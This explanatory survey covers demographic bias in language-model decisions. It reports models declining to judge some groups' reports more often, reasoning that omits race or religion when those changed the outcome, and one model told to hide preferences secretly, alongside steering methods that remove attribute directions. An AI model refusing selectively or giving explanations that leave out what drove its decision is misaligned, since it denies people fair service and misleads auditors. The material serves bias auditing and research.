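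Luna may have trusted Black reporters more only because it had already declined to assess the ones it would have trusted least. To check, Arnold and colleagues discarded some of its assessments of white reporters until equal shares of both groups remained. Luna still trusted Black reporters more, by 0.092 when the highest values were discarded and by 0.010 when the lowest were.

### Ten configurations, several kinds of behaviour

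The table covers nine of the ten configurations. A negative gap means that Black reporters had a lower overall reliability.

| Configuration | Black reporters declined | White reporters declined | Trust in Black reporters | Trust in white reporters | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 | −0.044 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 | −0.094 |
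| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.055 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high effort | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.017 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 15% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.77 | +0.013 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 | +0.033 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 | +0.050 |

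Among these nine, only Luna clearly declined to judge Black reporters more often. Terra, OpenAI's middle tier, seemed to decline them less often, but its 12-point difference at low effort is about two standard errors, and the 3-point difference at high effort could easily be chance. When Terra didn't decline, it rated almost every reporter completely reliable, although a fifth of the reports were false. Claude Opus 5 never declined in 1,320 sessions. It overrated everyone's reliability, and it overrated Black reporters the most.

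In the tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort, a safety layer refused 54 per cent of sessions before the model generated any text. It refused 66 per cent of sessions with Black reporters and 41 per cent of those with white reporters.

Adding any description of the reporter, even that they were tall or had arrived late, tended to raise the decline rate. Part of the effect is therefore a reaction to irrelevant detail, but that can't explain the difference between "Black" and "white", which are equally irrelevant. Higher reasoning effort widened Luna's racial gap from 21 to 37 points and raised Sonnet's decline rate across all descriptions from 8 to 23 per cent, but it lowered Terra's from 39 to 33 per cent.

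### Different words for the same group

Among the words for race and nationality, Luna at high effort declined most often when the reporter was described as "Indigenous", at 67 per cent. It cited the reporter's identity in only 3 per cent of those refusals, compared with 65 per cent of its refusals for "Black". Models sometimes named "Mexican" as an identity they should not use, particularly at higher effort, but never "French" or "Canadian".

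The four OpenAI configurations also played the game in Spanish. Their explanations for declining never mentioned *negro*, the direct translation of "Black", but 70 per cent of those about an *afrodescendiente* reporter cited that identity. *Indígena* came up in 37 per cent. Arnold and colleagues conclude that models apply their rules to words rather than to groups. These percentages describe the reasons the models gave, which may not be what caused them to decline.

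Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, counted how often GPT-5.2 refused to complete the same 4,900 sentences about social groups in English and Swahili, such as "A [group] is known for...". It refused 169 in English, including 17.8 per cent of those about a "Black person", and none in Swahili. Machine translation garbled some of the Swahili terms, so the model may not have recognised a few of the groups. Still, if the group alone triggered the refusals, the model should have refused at least some of the Swahili versions. Refusing to complete a sentence that invites a stereotype is easier to defend than ignoring what someone reports.

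### Two instructions that increased declines

Arnold and colleagues tried two obvious remedies on Luna at low effort. One was to tell the model that the reports "are not always accurate", which is true. Mean trust fell from 0.83 to 0.77, a sensible response to that warning. But the decline rate also rose, from 34 to 72 per cent for Black reporters and from 13 to 37 per cent for white ones, widening the gap from 21 to 35 points. On the log-odds scale, the gap grew only from about 1.2 to 1.5, so most of the change came from the model declining more often for both groups.

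The other instruction told Luna to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the reporter like any other participant. Luna complied by declining to judge between 63 and 93 per cent of the reporters in every group, including the group with no description. In the hiring tests, by contrast, instructions to ignore an attribute sometimes had little effect. The researchers tested only one wording of each instruction on this one configuration, so other models may respond differently.

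### Scoring trust against the truth

The researchers then changed the rules of the game. The same reporter announced a new chip in each of twelve rounds, and the model earned a score for the reliability q that it stated:

- score = 1 − (q − t)²

Here t is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. The rule rewards an accurate estimate. When 80 per cent of reports are true, always stating 0.8 earns an average of 0.84 per round, compared with 0.80 for always stating 1 (complete trust) and 0.75 for always stating 0.5.

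Scoring without feedback usually led models to refuse more often. When Luna at low effort wasn't told which reports were true, it declined to judge 97 to 100 per cent of reporters in the first round and stayed at one half throughout. Sonnet and Terra also declined most reporters, Opus didn't change, and Haiku declined fewer than before. Luna's choice is understandable, since one half guarantees a score of 0.75 whether the report is true or false, and without feedback Luna has no evidence that 0.8 would score higher.

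Showing the model the reporter's chip after each round worked much better. Luna's average estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76, and the difference between Black and white reporters with identical records stayed within one standard error of zero in every round. Its estimates followed Laplace's rule of succession:

- q = (true reports so far + 1) / (reports so far + 2)

Before any report, the rule gives one half. After eleven reports, nine of them true, it gives 10/13, or 0.77.

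By the last rounds, the racial difference was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations that played this version. Opus initially trusted Black reporters at 0.90 and white reporters at 0.82, then lowered both as false reports appeared. Luna, Terra and Sonnet instead declined 80 to 100 per cent of all reporters in the first round. Their early equality arose because they declined most or all reporters, so it would not help a person who gets to make only one report.

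Most organisations would struggle to copy this arrangement. A recruiter may wait a year to find out whether an applicant's claims were true, and never finds out about the people she rejected. A hospital can check a patient's account against test results within hours, but it may see that patient only once. It would then have to use the records of similar patients, and grouping patients by race or nationality would bring that attribute back into the judgement.

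### From urns to job applicants and patients

In the game, the model has almost nothing except the description to judge the reporter by, whereas a job application includes qualifications and work history. The reporter also sounds unsure in every session, adding "I'm not sure how much that tells us, though". This can't by itself create a racial gap, because every reporter uses the same words, but it may have made the model decline more often than it would with a confident speaker.

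A more realistic test found no clear bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, most of them about job applications, loans and emergency patients. They varied the names to suggest race and gender, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. Only 0.4 per cent of answers were unusable. None of the 36 main comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the results rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 places in a list of four. For lending and triage, they rule out only much larger penalties.

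This is consistent with the urn results. Both studies tested Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and neither model showed a clear tendency to decline Black reporters more often. Luna did show that tendency, but it wasn't in the hiring test. Vohra and Ravikiran also used names instead of stating race, switched off reasoning for most models, and asked for bare numbers, which left little room to decline. The urn game shows that some models discard information from one group more than another, but a hospital or an employer can't use it to estimate how often that would happen in its own system.

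A hospital could test for it more directly. Suppose a patient says her chest pain began an hour ago, and nothing else in the file confirms it. The hospital could run the case with and without her statement, under different descriptions of the patient. If adding the statement raises the model's urgency rating for white patients but doesn't change it for Black patients, the model is discarding what Black patients say.

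### Audits that leave out refusals

Dropping refusals can hide a gap even in a simple approval test. Suppose a bank's model assesses 980 of 1,000 Canadian applicants and 900 of 1,000 Nigerians, and approves 60 per cent of those it assesses in each group. An auditor who drops the refusals will find no gap. But the model has approved 588 Canadians and 540 Nigerians, a gap of 4.8 percentage points among all applicants.

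Some audits exclude such answers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models on résumés and dropped every response that contained neither "yes" nor "no". Asking for a single word may have kept such responses rare, but the largest racial gap was only 3 points, so even a small racial imbalance in refusals could affect that gap. Tamkin and colleagues' discrimination score also leaves out every answer except "yes" and "no", so it would be misleading for a model that often declines to answer.

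Restoring excluded refusals to the data doesn't help if the scoring tool can't count them as a harm. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions, for example as tenants or co-workers. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. When asked how it would feel, it refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When asked what to do, it refused 58 and 33. Sanctions on North Korea may explain part of this difference.

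The researchers then ran seven common bias-scoring tools on the answers, with and without the refusals. A polite refusal contains no insult, so most tools that could distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones rated it harmless. Including refusals therefore made the answers about North Koreans look less biased. One word list registered more bias, but only because it listed "can" as a hurtful word and its software split "can't" in two. These tools score one response at a time, so none can detect that a model refuses one group more often than another. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the remaining answers.

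In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) recorded every answer as correct, incorrect or refused, which is how they found that Claude 3 Opus often refused less educated non-native speakers. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a category for partial refusals. The requests must also be comparable, because raw refusal rates can mislead when some groups appear more often in toxic prompts, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns. Matched pairs avoid this problem.

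Counting refusals is also easy to get wrong. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't", but their first search missed 20 refusals about North Koreans because Llama's replies used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Without those 20, Llama's refusal rate on questions about what to do appeared to be 1.15 times as high for North Koreans as for Americans. The corrected ratio was 1.76.

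## What the model's written reasons leave out

All the tests so far compare answers to several versions of a request. Reading the explanation that comes with a single decision would take much less work. Most chatbots can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a loan officer might expect to find the applicant's nationality in that text if it affected the decision.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave early evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) reused 30 questions from a test involving social stereotypes that Turpin and colleagues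 had designed. It reports an example in which people's identity strongly affected the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but was missing from the models' explanations.

### Sixty-three résumés

Karvonen and Marks found that a real employer's text could bring back a race gap in hiring. They also searched the justifications from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. No justification mentioned race or gender, even where the gap was statistically significant. However, the prompt had asked for only one or two sentences, which left little room for a full account.

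In a further test, Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male ones. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. None of its reasoning about those résumés acknowledged race or gender.

One of these résumés describes about 20 years of military IT work and a degree in electrical engineering. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, Claude called the candidate's skills "transferable" and recommended an interview "despite some format issues". When the name was Todd Baker, Claude gave the military background and the résumé's format as reasons for rejection. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so an auditor who read only one would have no reason to be suspicious.

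Some of the 63 flips may have happened by chance, in which case there was no influence to report. But chance flips should favour each group about equally often, so they are unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points. The prompt also included an instruction not to let race or gender affect the decision, which may have discouraged Claude from mentioning them.

### Searching for attributes nobody chose in advance

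Karvonen and Marks decided beforehand to look for race and gender. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice of attributes. They call an attribute an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

- Changing the attribute shifts the model's yes-or-no decisions in one direction more than chance would explain.
- The model cites the attribute as a reason in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flips.

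A paraphrase counts as citing the attribute, and so does dismissing it as "not a factor". Merely repeating it from the application does not.

The search has six steps:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications, but not the tested model's decisions, and proposes attributes that might sway a biased reader.
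2. A second model writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite.
3. A third model rates up to 100 of these pairs for unrelated changes. The attribute stays only if at least 75 per cent of the pairs pass.
4. The tested model judges the original applications. Any attribute that it cites in more than 30 per cent of its answers drops out.
5. The tested model judges both versions of 200 applications, and the number doubles at each later stage. Another model reads the reasoning wherever the decision flipped, and the attribute drops out if more than 30 per cent of those cases cite it.
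6. McNemar's test checks whether the remaining attributes have a consistent effect.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. Suppose a model judges 2,500 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. In 220 pairs it approves only the applicant from a minority religion, and in 130 it approves only the one from the majority religion. The gap is (220 − 130) / 2,500, or 3.6 percentage points. The test statistic is

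- (220 − 130)² / (220 + 130) = 23.1

If religion had no effect, each of the 350 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and the difference between the two directions would typically be about √350, or 19. The difference of 90 in this invented example is 4.8 times as large, and the square of that ratio is the test statistic, 23.1. A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level if the researcher runs only one test. With 100 attributes to test, Arcuschin and colleagues' correction would divide the 5 per cent by 100, which raises the threshold to about 12.1, still well below 23.1.

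To test their method, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to follow certain preferences secretly and others openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues applied the search to seven models released in 2025, using decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. It produced 52 findings of unverbalized bias, with gaps of 1.5 to 6 points overall and roughly 3 to 5 points in hiring. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. There were fewer than 52 distinct biases, because the search tested gender in several ways, such as changing a pronoun or a first name.

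About a third of the findings have 95 per cent confidence intervals that include zero, but those intervals are probably too wide. The formula used to calculate them treats the two versions as unrelated samples, which usually overstates the uncertainty for matched pairs.

The table shows some of the unverbalized biases alongside three attributes that models cited openly.

| Attribute the model favoured | Task | Gap in points | Flipped cases that cite it |
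|---|---|---|---|
| Living near the job | Hiring | 20.0 | 100% |
| Willingness to learn | Hiring | 18.0 | 100% |
| International experience | Hiring | 11.5 | 100% |
| Minority ethnicity | Loans | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Formal writing | Loans | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Female | Admissions | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Spanish fluency | Hiring | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Minority religion | Loans | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Fluent English | Loans | 3.5 | 1.0% |

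The results for ethnicity and religion come from Claude Sonnet 4.

An audit limited to race and gender would miss attributes such as Spanish fluency and formal writing. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, preferred Spanish speakers for an IT job at Meta whose description didn't mention languages. The researchers then gave four other models 200 résumé pairs for each of four languages. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to 2 points. Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. This suggests the models responded partly to ethnicity and not only to language skills, but none of these follow-up results passed the corrected significance test.

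Advice that changes with how formal and fluent an applicant's English is could disadvantage immigrants and people with less schooling, even when the application doesn't state their background. Both versions of a loan application gave the same income, debts and credit score, so the writing style added little evidence about whether the applicant could repay.

### Attributes that the model cites openly

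An attribute can have a large effect on decisions without being an unverbalized bias. Living near the job had the largest gap in the table, and the models cited it in every flipped case. The pairs for this attribute compared an address in the employer's city with one in a distant country, so the result matters to an employer who tries to treat foreign applicants equally. When a model cites an attribute, the employer can see that it affected the decision and judge whether it should have.

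Models may cite an attribute that influences their decisions in one task but usually leave it out of their reasoning in another. English proficiency raised acceptance by 21.5 points in a hiring test, and the model cited it in 79 per cent of its reasoning. In loan decisions, three models favoured English proficiency by 2 to 5 points but usually didn't cite it.

The search is therefore a poor way to show that an attribute has no effect. Of the 152 attributes it considered for Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, three were unverbalized biases and 22 had no significant effect. It dropped another 59 because Claude cited them too often when its decision flipped. It dropped the remaining 68 before testing their effect, because Claude often cited them when judging the original applications.

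xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast seemed the most open about its reasons. In admissions, it cited race in 67.5 per cent of ordinary answers for one version of the attribute, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In one answer it inferred from the name Shanice that an applicant probably belonged to an underrepresented minority, which it said "adds diversity value". Only GPT-4.1's effect, 2.6 points, has direct support. Arcuschin and colleagues write that the same bias operates in both models, but the search had removed this attribute for Grok before testing it.

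The search also counts an attribute as openly cited when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes described demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If race affected the decision anyway, that statement would be false, but the search would still count race as openly cited.

### Pairs that change more than one thing

The check for unrelated changes removed 42 per cent of the proposed attributes, including almost two thirds of those for hiring. Age was one of the hiring attributes removed. The model writing the pairs made a candidate seem older by adding jobs going back twenty years, and younger by cutting the work history to three years. A preference for either version could therefore be about experience rather than age. A person designing the test could have changed the dates without changing the number of years worked.

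The check is imperfect. One of the researchers rated 75 pairs on a five-point scale, and 80 per cent of the scores were within one point of the checking model's. In one pair about formal writing, the casual applicant wants a loan to "take a nice vacation" and have "some great times", while the formal applicant wants a holiday that will let "my family and me" recharge. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual request and approved the formal one, but the formal version also mentions a family and makes the holiday sound more necessary. A consistent effect over many pairs therefore shows that the rewriting changes the model's decisions, but the change may not be due to formality.

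### What the 30 per cent threshold can hide

Moving the 30 per cent threshold slightly would change few results. Of 1,185 combinations of model and attribute that produced flipped decisions, 8 per cent had citation rates between 20 and 40 per cent, and more than half had rates above 50 per cent. The model that judged whether the reasoning cited an attribute agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 responses. When they disagreed, the model tended to find citations that the readers did not. That error would make the search miss some unverbalized biases, but not report false ones.

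Chance flips create a different problem by lowering the citation rate. In the example with 220 flips one way and 130 the other, suppose religion only ever helps minority applicants. The 130 flips are then all due to chance, which should produce about as many in the other direction. Religion therefore caused only about 90 of the 350 flips. A model that cited religion in exactly those 90 cases would have a citation rate of 26 per cent, and the search would wrongly label its reasoning as omitting religion.

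The actual result for religion is close to this example. The reported gap and significance level imply about 350 flipped pairs, and Claude cited religion in 12.4 per cent of them, roughly half the rate an accurate account would require. The evidence is much stronger for ethnicity, where the same calculation gives about 150 flips. Ethnicity caused around 90 of these, or 60 per cent, yet Claude cited it in only 1.7 per cent of the 150. Auditors could avoid the problem by running the same version twice to estimate how many flips are due to chance, then comparing the citation rate with the share of flips that are not.

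### Leaving out a reason and concealing it

A model that omits an attribute from its explanation isn't necessarily hiding it. Hiding it would require the model to represent the attribute's influence on its decision and omit the attribute for that reason. Gemma 3 27B could keep a preference out of its reasoning when instructed to, but the ordinary tests included no such instruction. The model may be unable to detect that religion mattered, because it processes one application at a time and an effect of 3.7 points becomes visible only across thousands of pairs.

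The reasons a model does give may still have affected its decision. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint that influenced the answer. For example, Claude rejected one of two loan applicants who differed only in religion. Religion may have changed how Claude described their identical debts, and that description may have led to the rejection. If so, the explanation would accurately report that the debts, as Claude described them, led to the rejection, but omit religion's effect on the description.

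Comparing explanations can reveal what a single one omits. In one of the ethnicity pairs, a janitor applying for a loan reports an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure "a strong income level" and approved the loan. Claude should have questioned the implausible income in both cases. In Arnold and colleagues' urn game, two models gave similarly neutral explanations for different trust values, 0.5 and 0.9.

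Sometimes the explanations differ only in their choice of words. *Before a Human Reads the Name* compared the reasons that five models gave for hiring decisions on matched résumés. Warmth-related words made up a larger share of the adjectives used for women than for men in every model, by 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points, and words suggesting agency made up a smaller share. A reader could not detect either pattern from one explanation. "Strong" accounted for about two thirds of the agency adjectives, so the difference in agency words may depend heavily on that single word.

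### Whether newer models disclose more

Newer reasoning models are more likely to mention hints that researchers plant in quiz questions. Young gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a supposed answer key. When a hint changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8 per cent of cases and the later DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9 per cent. QwQ-32B did so in 56.3 per cent and the later Qwen3.5-27B in 68.3 per cent. An earlier study found only 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, so the results depend heavily on how such tests are worded and scored.

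Much of this disclosure never reaches the user. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its traces and in none of its answers. An organisation that stores only final answers would lose most of this evidence.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' final answers acknowledge a user's suggestion when it changed the result. They asked 11 leading models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information it depended on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but in at most one of four attempts without it. Claude Opus 5.5 named 10 per cent of influential suggestions and GPT-6.1-sol 17 per cent. GPT-5.5 named 55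 per cent, but it also wrongly named 23 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference.

Results for planted hints may not carry over to personal attributes, which neither Young nor Zhou and colleagues tested. A suggested answer is easy to recognise as an outside influence, whereas a name or religion is part of the case the model has to assess. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares its base model but lacks its reasoning training. In loan decisions, each model had three biases that it did not mention. QwQ cited 96 of the 99 attributes that had a significant effect, and the other model cited 104 of 107. The researchers conclude that reasoning training changed which biases went unmentioned, not how many. Those totals can include ordinary financial attributes such as income, so they are a weak measure of openness about race or gender. Both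 models are also old by current standards.

Developers can train models to report influences more accurately. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model when its explanation mentions an added detail if and only if that detail changed the decision. Zhou and colleagues instead tested a model with and without each piece of information, used the results to correct the final line of its answers, and trained it on the corrected answers. Before this training, Qwen3-8B credited none of the suggestions that influenced it. Afterwards it missed 14 per cent of them, but its false credits rose from 1 to 14 per cent.

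When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to report influences using only examples of users' suggestions, it became worse at reporting the influence of other information, such as search results. A model trained to report the influence of a user's suggestion might still fail to mention an applicant's nationality. Training it to do so would probably require matched pairs of applicants who differ only in nationality. Better disclosure would not by itself reduce nationality's effect on the decision.

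## Where the effect comes from inside the model

Comparing a model's answers can show that a personal attribute changed a decision, but the attribute is often missing from the model's written reasons. Researchers with a copy of the model can also examine the calculation behind an answer, then alter one part of it and see whether the decision changes.

### Finding an attribute among the activations

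A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Every layer of the network revises these lists, and the final version determines the next word.

No single number usually stands for race or gender. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that information about race and ethnicity spreads across many internal units, which can reflect group labels or related places and languages. Researchers can still often summarise such information as a direction, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list. To find one for gender, they run the same applications with women's names and again with men's, average the activations in each set, and subtract:

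- direction = average activation for women − average activation for men

The salaries, debts and job titles are the same in both sets, so they largely cancel out, leaving a direction that represents the average effect of changing the name. For any new application, the researchers can then calculate how far its activations lie along that direction, which is called the component.

Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the activations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on an open Llama 2 model. They used 13,900 conversations in which language models played users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes. On conversations held back from training, the best probes identified the right group 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

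A probe may detect a user's attribute in the model's activations, but that doesn't show that the model uses it. Chen's team shifted the activations towards one group and asked the model for advice again. Before the shift, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After a shift towards low social status, its answer was that no direct flights were available. A traveller's social status doesn't change which flights exist, so this was worse service rather than useful tailoring.

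Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on introductions that either stated an attribute or gave no information about it, then applied them to simulated conversations in which the user stated no attributes. After stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified Gemma 2 9B's user as Asian 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral topics. But when the user asked directly about an attribute such as race, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 per cent of answers, so asking a chatbot what it has assumed may reveal little.

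Probes trained on such simple prompts can fail on ordinary conversation. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that gave an explicit cue about the user before an unrelated task. These probes had average F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 there. The scores measure how well the probes matched the model's own multiple-choice guesses about the user, not the user's actual attributes.

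### Watching the recommendations change

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether hints about a user affect recommendations through the model's activations. GPT-4o wrote matched conversations with and without such hints, which included a Kwanzaa celebration and a question about playground games. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. Across five open models, larger internal differences between the two versions often went with larger changes in the films, with correlations of up to 0.87. Hints that the user was White hardly changed the recommendations, and the correlation for those hints was weak.

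The researchers then reduced the component along an attribute's direction in three of the models:

- new component = (1 − α) × old component

Setting α to 1 removes the component. In Mistral 7B, editing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-stereotyped films by up to 16.9 percentage points and left the share of race-stereotyped films almost unchanged. The edit was less selective in Qwen3-8B, where targeting race lowered the share of race-stereotyped films by 13.0 points and that of age-stereotyped films by 10.4.

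Yan and colleagues report that their edit changed Qwen3-8B's recommendations up to 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics did. For that comparison they set α to 5, which turns a component of 2 into −8. This edit pushes the activations well past neutral to the opposite side, so the result doesn't show that simply removing the component would have as large an advantage over the instruction.

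The hints also introduce a topic. A model may recommend children's films to someone who mentions playground games because of the games, without inferring the person's age. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of inferred age, and that removing the age direction could take away recommendations that suit a child.

A model's activations can differ between demographic groups without its decisions differing. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built an "expertise" direction from statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their opposites. Gemma-2 2B approved 49.6 per cent of candidates in a hiring test. Pushing its activations towards expertise raised this to 74.6 per cent, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8 per cent. The expertise component also varied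 between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases that might surface elsewhere. That is a reason to test more tasks, but the internal difference alone is not evidence of biased hiring decisions.

### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks used attribute directions to close the gaps that anti-bias instructions had left in their hiring test. They took activations from the invented decisions of Tamkin and colleagues, then applied the resulting edit to real résumés. At each layer, the edit works as follows:

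1. Average the activations for each group, giving r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation, so that numbers which vary widely for everyone don't dominate. Scale the result to length 1 and call it u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction: b = (r₁·u + r₂·u) / 2.
4. Replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

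The dot in v·u means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, which gives the component of v along u. Because u has length 1, u·u = 1, and the new component is

- v′·u = v·u − (v·u − b) × 1 = b

The edit therefore sets every activation's component along u to b and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied it to race and gender together, at every token and layer. If the two directions aren't at right angles, correcting the component along one slightly changes the component along the other, so neither lands exactly on its midpoint.

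Suppose the average component is 8 for applicants with White names and 2 for those with Black names, so the midpoint is 5. One White applicant has a component of 7 and an otherwise identical Black applicant has 3. If each unit lowers the log-odds of an interview by 0.1, the Black applicant's log-odds are 0.4 higher. The White applicant might then have a 50 per cent chance of an interview and the Black applicant a 60 per cent chance. The edit moves both components to 5, which gives both applicants a 55 per cent chance.

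Setting the component to zero would also make the two applicants equal, but it would give every applicant a value outside the usual range of 2 to 8. In early tests, this simpler edit worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers. Moving the component to the midpoint keeps the activations closer to values the model normally produces.

With the midpoint edit, the remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even with the realistic employer text that had produced gaps of up to 12 points. The table shows two possible side effects of the edit, a lower score on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and a change in the overall interview rate in the realistic setting.

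| Model | Points lost on MMLU | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changed interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this is hard to accept for Gemma-3 12B, whose overall rate rose by 13.5 points. If two equally large groups start 12 points apart and both end up between their old rates, the average can move by at most 6 points. The edit therefore probably also made the model more lenient towards everyone. An employer would have to check for this as carefully as for the gap between groups.

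The edit also worked in the test that replaced names with the alumni networks of two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two predominantly White ones, Georgetown and Emory. It generally reduced the gap to below 2.5 points, even though it used a direction derived from names in unrelated decisions. The models therefore seem to process the college and the name partly in the same way. Race is the most likely common factor, though a college can suggest more than race and names can also suggest social class.

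### An edit that failed on a new layout

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success applying an edit to new prompts. They used fictional university and job applicants whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. They searched for a set of directions rather than subtracting averages. Copying the contents of those directions from one applicant to another was meant to have the same effect on the decision as swapping the names. In Gemma 2B, the set took up 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at one layer. At the best location, copying the contents gave the same decision as swapping the names 85 per cent of the time.

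They then replaced each applicant's contents with the average over all races. They measured bias by giving the same profile a name from each of the four groups and taking the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions, on a scale from 0 to 50. The score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring.

Editing the race directions found in the admissions task also reduced bias in hiring. When the application listed the same kinds of facts as bullet points instead of sentences, the edit lowered the bias score but cut the acceptance rate from 41 per cent to 4, which made the model useless. The bulleted prompt also described the university as less selective, so the layout may not be the only cause. When the application stated the applicant's race, the edit lowered the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8. But replacing the model's entire activation at that layer with an average lowered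 it to 5.1, so little of the reduction can be attributed to the race directions.

Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks had better results. Their models were much larger, and they changed one direction per attribute, while Nguyen and Tan changed a quarter of the dimensions. They also derived their directions from many kinds of decision, which may have averaged out features specific to any one prompt. No experiment has varied these choices separately. Until one does, an organisation should test an edit on its own prompts, in every layout it uses.

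### What the edits prove

If changing only the component along one direction closes a gap, that component must have contributed to the gap. This result is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it comes from changing the suspected cause and observing the effect.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compared directions from pairs of names in different racial groups with control directions from pairs in the same group. The control directions were much smaller and much less effective at turning approvals into denials, so a change of name alone doesn't explain the effect.

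An edit might also change the answer format without changing the judgement. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) proposes keeping the edit fixed and rearranging the answer options, to see whether the effect follows an answer's meaning or its position. A similar check for the hiring tests would be to ask the model whether to reject the candidate, and see if the same edit still closes the gap.

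Removing a model's inference about a user can be harder than replacing it. Neplenbroek and colleagues could shift a model's representation of a user back towards the identity the user had stated. They also tried shifting it towards "no information" when the user had stated no identity, but the models' stories and recommendations then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

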